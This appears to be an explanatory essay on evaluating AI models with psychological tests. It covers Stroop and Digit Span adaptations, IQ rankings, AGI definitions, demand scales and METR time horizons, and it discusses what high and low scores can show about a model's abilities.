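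The other study, a 2025 preprint titled *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, got more attention. Patel, Wang and Fan showed models lists of colour words and asked for the ink colours. The models failed as the lists got longer, and the researchers concluded that the models' architecture lacks executive control. PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News, which reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did very badly on long lists.

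Patel told PsyPost that the Stroop task was fitting because these models depend on attention. In a language model, attention is a calculation of how much each token should influence the others, so the name it shares with human attention is a weak reason to expect the two to serve the same function. Allan (2026) reported in *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* that the study was causing controversy on Reddit.

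The conclusion about architecture is open to objection. A list of 40 words also requires the model to keep its place in an image, which is separate from the control being tested. The drop in accuracy counts as a failure of control only to the extent that the model does better on equally long lists without conflict.

The wording of the question also matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on single words with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. One model named the ink colour 31% of the time under one explicit instruction and 60% under another. Across the study, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The scores near the top of that range suggest that the shared architecture doesn't make control impossible, although a model that does well on single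 words may still fail on a long list.

In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate whether they had to report a word or its colour. Conflict between the two lowered their accuracy, but not because they favoured reading, so the result doesn't support the Neuroscience News claim that an automatic reading habit caused the failures. People do have such a habit, and a conflicting word disturbs their colour naming far more than a conflicting colour disturbs their reading.

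Text versions of the Stroop task also give mixed results. Two open models got every item right on the version in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), while most of the smaller models in CogBattery did badly on its version. Across the studies, conflicting information often lowers models' accuracy. The size of the drop depends on the model, the instruction and the length of the task, so it is hard to argue that the architecture has a general deficit.

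### A control that changes one thing

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, shows how to isolate conflict from everything else. The prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Under the new definition the answer is "forest", but the usual meaning suggests "hospital". The control replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and keeps "forest" and "hospital" as the two candidates. For each prompt,

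preference = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

interference = preference in the control − preference with "doctor"

In one small Gemma model, the preference for "forest" averaged 16.64 over six control words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. The model still strongly preferred "forest" in both cases, so an accuracy score would have been perfect and shown no interference. All 11 small open models showed some interference on average.

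### Digit span, rebuilt for a model

A fair version of Digit Span for a language model can measure how accurately the model rearranges a list of digits, but not how many digits it holds in mind, because the list stays in view. Reversing the list is a suitable task, since CogBattery's models got 75% right on forward lists of nine digits but only 61% on backward lists of three.

The tester should generate new random lists of digits for every run, make some of them far longer than the human limit of nine, and use several wordings of the instruction. The digits need separators, because a tokenizer may otherwise merge several into one token, and the model would then also have to work out which digits the token contains. The model should take the test once giving only the answer and once writing out its steps, and the tester should report the two scores separately.

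Marking should go digit by digit. If each digit is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

probability of a perfect list of *n* digits = qⁿ

If a model gets each digit right with probability *q* = 0.99, it gets 91% of nine-digit lists completely right but only 37% of 100-digit lists. Its "span", the length at which it gets half the lists right, would be about 69 digits. That span would reflect a constant 1% error rate per digit, not a limit on capacity. A capacity limit would make accuracy per digit fall as the lists get longer.

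The main control is to have the model copy the same lists in their original order, using the same format. A model that can't do this has trouble reading the list or producing the output, so its reversing score is a poor measure of its ability to rearrange items. The tester should also look for wrong answers that repeat the list in its original order, which would suggest that the model ignored or misunderstood the instruction.

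Running a few simple programs on the test is also worthwhile, to check for shortcuts. *Logical subspace in LLMs* reports that in an early version of one of its reasoning tasks, a rule that only checked whether a word had appeared got all 800 items right. When the task is to reverse a list of ten random digits, a program that just copied the list would get about 10% of the digits right, so this shortcut does no harm.

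The human baseline should come from people who do the same typed task under two conditions, with the list on screen and after it has disappeared. They shouldn't take notes if they are being compared with a model that gives only the answer. A third condition with pencil and paper would match a model that writes out its steps. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average is about ±10 points with 11 people and about ±3 with 100.

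Suppose lists of ten digits produced these invented results:

| | Copying | Reversing | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, answer only | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| People, list on screen | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| People, list gone | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The model scores 25 points higher at reversing than people working from memory, as in the published norms, but 13 points lower than people who can see the list. Reversing lowers the model's score by an extra 18 − 4 = 14 points. Misreading the list can't explain much of that, since the model copies it almost perfectly.

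The tester could then report that this model, answering directly, reverses a visible ten-digit list less accurately than people do, but still couldn't convert that result to a Wechsler scaled score. People's accuracy drops 38 points when the list disappears, which shows how much of their difficulty comes from memory. There is no comparable figure for the model because its list never disappears.

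## What cognitive scores say about the capability of frontier models

A well-designed Digit Span test shows how accurately a model can reverse a list, but it doesn't directly measure how well the model would do a company's accounts. In people, cognitive scores help predict performance at such work, but researchers have not yet shown that this holds for models.

*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs that researchers first have to define and identify. Some groups now try to measure a model's abilities and infer from them what it can do, while others test the model directly on the work in question.

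### IQ rankings

The website Tracking AI gives models IQ scores from two sets of puzzles. One is a public test in the style of Mensa Norway, and the other is a private test kept offline to reduce the chance that a model has trained on the questions. In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新* (2026). They were the first models to pass 130. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus scored between about 117 and 123. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

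Models score higher on the public test than on the private one. OpenAI's o3 got 136 on the public test in April 2025 and 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one in seven people score above 116, far more than score above 136. Contamination may explain the difference between the two tests, but the private puzzles may also be harder. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that models had passed 140 on the public test by July 2026.

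OpenAI's o1 got 25 of 35 public questions right. Maxim Lott of Tracking AI then wrote private questions to check that result, and o1 still outscored its rivals, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. This is decent evidence that o1 was better at this kind of puzzle and hadn't just memorised the answers.

A few questions can make a large difference to an IQ score. *AIs ranked by IQ* describes March 2024 tests in which the tester put the Mensa Norway puzzles into words, as if for a blind person. One model averaged 13 right answers out of 35 over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85. The official scale stops there, so the tester extended it downwards at 3 points per question. If the private test converts answers to points at a similar rate, GPT-5.6 beat Claude 5 Fable by about two questions. Several versions of GPT-5.6 also got the same score, so the test may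 no longer separate the best models.

GPT-4 Turbo's verbal index on the Wechsler scale was also 136, but that was a different test, and its perceptual index was only 50.

GPT-5.6 solved about as many of these puzzles as a person with an IQ of 136 would, provided that Tracking AI calibrated the private set well. Its score also suggests real progress since o3, if the set hasn't changed. IQ is interesting in people because someone this good at puzzles is probably above average at most mental work, but GPT-5.6's score doesn't support the same inference about the model. ETtoday similarly notes that the score doesn't cover factual accuracy, tool use, long-term planning or performance in real jobs.

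A second project, AI IQ, estimates IQs for more than 50 models and places them on a bell curve. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that supporters find it a clear guide to a confusing market, while critics call the approach misleading. Both are partly right, but a plain ranking would be just as clear and wouldn't invite comparison with people.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

A broader approach starts from a theory of human abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They based their ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points:

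| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from tasks with images or sound (4 for vision, 6 for hearing and 2 within working memory). A company that sends the model only text would not benefit from those 12.

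Some of these scores seem to conflict with earlier results. GPT-4 gets 2 out of 10 for working memory here, while GPT-4 Turbo's working-memory index on the Wechsler scale was 150. These results are compatible because only 2 of the 10 points are for text, and GPT-4 got both. The theory-of-mind results are harder to reconcile. GPT-4 gets 0 out of 2, although it matched or beat people on several tests of that ability. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' example questions describes a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips and asks whether Mary, who has just picked it up in a supermarket, is likely to know about the mould. A model can do well on classic false-belief stories and still fail questions like this, so knowing that a test is meant to measure theory of mind isn't enough to predict the model's score.

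The total also depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If only the first four abilities in the table counted, GPT-4 would score 45% and GPT-5 90%. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up points. If a model's total were its lowest ability score, both models would get 0%. The researchers warn that a model could reach 90% and still be badly impaired because it can't store new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

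Another objection is that the definition has example tasks but no fixed set of questions, so people grading a model by hand can arrive at different scores. The lack of fixed questions keeps the definition from going out of date with any one dataset, but leaves the reliability of the 27% and 57% scores unknown. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports the fixed list of abilities because it stops developers from counting only favourable ones. But the paper points out that covering many abilities isn't the same as coping with new conditions, and that the definition doesn't state whether a model may rely on prompts. The list is also based on differences between people, and CogBattery's human categories hardly helped predict models' scores.

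Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a direct predictor of automation. They explicitly avoid claiming that GPT-5's score of 57% means it could do 57% of an educated adult's work.

### Google DeepMind's plan for a profile

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a stricter way to compare models with people. They argue that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', lack solid human comparisons. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

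The proposal has three steps:

1. Give the system many private tasks for each faculty, and have a third party check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Report the share of those people that the system beats on each faculty.

This would fix several problems with the GPT-4 studies, which often borrowed human scores from people who took a different version of the test. But it is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems. The researchers also think there are large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build new tests.

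One of the imaginary systems beats the human median on all ten faculties. That sounds like an average person, but few people would manage it. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly as human tests do, then

share of people above the median on all *n* faculties = 1 / (n + 1)

which is about 9% for ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. A system that falls below the median on one faculty therefore has something in common with at least nine people in ten.

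Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this makes some scores harder to interpret. For example, a history quiz stops measuring memory if the system can search the internet. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the actual work. They expect long tasks to be hard for a system that can't plan. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

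### Rating the questions as well as the model

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict directly which questions a model will get right. An average score is little help with this. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics contest doesn't show which questions it will get right, even if one is known to be very easy and another very hard.

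The researchers describe questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. For each scale, a written guide explains how to rate the demands of a question from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A false-belief story might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model does the rating, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, that model was GPT-4o. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers tested 15 models.

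To measure a model, they plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand. The point where success falls away indicates its level on that scale. They illustrate the prediction with a simplified case of four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model falls short on the second scale, so the table can be used both to predict that it will fail and to explain why. In practice, the researchers get better results by training a small statistical model on the ratings. This predictor forecast success on individual questions better than two kinds of predictor that use only the question's text. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen, where a company would most need a prediction.

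The extra scales deal with some of the problems described earlier. One rates how unusual a question is, because a model is more likely to have seen a common question in training. Another rates volume. A question made up of ten easy additions, all of which must be right, takes no more mathematical ability than a single addition, but a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

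Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantitative problems and understanding other minds. They also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are meant to measure. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of the total score. Even researchers who start from the same theory of human cognition disagree about which parts of it apply to models.

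The method still predicts answers to test questions, whereas most jobs involve many steps, feedback and changing instructions. Zhou and colleagues describe their work as a prerequisite for testing under those conditions. A company could already have its own tasks rated and compare the ratings with a model's profile, but it would need to test the model on a sample of those tasks to learn how far to trust the prediction.

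### Measuring work by how long it takes people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of its abilities. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

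A time horizon in hours is much easier to relate to work than an IQ, but it can be very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval was so wide because the test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long these would take a person, and the best models could complete nearly all the tasks.

The choice of tasks matters here too. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of

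1.55 / 0.65 ≈ 2.4 for one version and 1.55 / 0.43 ≈ 3.6 for the other

although none of the models had changed.

By November 2026, METR had concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are expensive to use because people have to mark the answers, and timing an expert on a single task can take weeks.

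Progress on tasks a computer can mark may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Its size is uncertain, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a separate index of capability and because some of the tasks employees give a model may be impossible. Even a gap a tenth as large would matter to anyone planning to hand work over to a model.

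### What a cognitive score adds

Anyone choosing a model can already look up its results on tests that resemble work. The Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, contains no psychological tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, office work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the index. One coding test measures whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of the current index uses private questions or answers. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

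A cognitive score is only useful for prediction if it adds something to results like these. Suppose the average of several benchmarks correlates with success at some kind of work at *r*₁ = 0.85, and a cognitive battery does so at *r*₂ = 0.80. Suppose also that the two correlate with each other at *r*₁₂ = 0.86, which is the figure Haznitrama and colleagues found for their battery. The share of the variation in work performance that both together account for is

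R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) ≈ 0.74

The benchmarks alone account for 0.85² ≈ 0.72 of the variance, so the battery adds about 2 percentage points, although it looked like a good predictor by itself. The first two correlations are invented, and nobody has published a comparison that would establish the real values.

A score for each ability may be more useful than the total. If a model keeps making mistakes with floor plans, separate tests of reading shapes and planning in words would help show which ability is failing. In the 2026 batteries, several models had large gaps between their text and image scores, which an overall benchmark score can hide. Knowing the cause of a failure lets a developer work on it, though a buyer may only need to know that the model fails.

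### Matching the test to the decision

| Approach | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IQ ranking | A rough order of models on one kind of puzzle | Performance on anything else |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | A list of broad gaps, such as long-term memory | Whether other graders would agree |
| DeepMind's profile, once the tests exist | The share of people a system beats on each faculty | How each faculty relates to real work |
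| Demand scales | A prediction for a particular question, with a reason | Work with many steps |
| Time horizon | The length of task a model completes half the time | Messier work, and other fields |
| Trial of the task itself | Direct evidence for that task and setup | Other tasks and later versions |

A developer about to sell a bookkeeping assistant should test it on bookkeeping, and probably needs nothing from the first three rows. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack can't try every attack, so they have to rely partly on inference from its general abilities. Demand scales look the most promising for this, since they could at least help the regulator choose which attacks to try first.

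### Why a low score is weaker evidence

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, for example because it uses its tools badly or is too cautious to commit to an answer, as GPT-4 was on the faux pas test. A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one, provided that the model hasn't seen the answers and can't use a shortcut.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. These invented figures show how much one result should change that estimate:

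| Test | Passes if able | Passes if not able | Chance it is able after a pass | Chance it is able after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with controls | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Leaked to the training data | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Private, after serious attempts to help the model succeed | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

On the first test, a pass raises the estimate by 42 points and a fail lowers it by only 20. On the leaked test, neither result changes the estimate much, so a high score is strong evidence only when the test is well protected.

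The last row matters most to a regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability. A low score is convincing only after testers have tried several prompts, allowed written reasoning and given the model good tools. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from the software around the models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing models inside those products. A model that fails in a basic setup might succeed in the products customers use. But testers who keep trying new setups on the same questions will eventually get some passes by luck, so they should confirm any pass on fresh questions.
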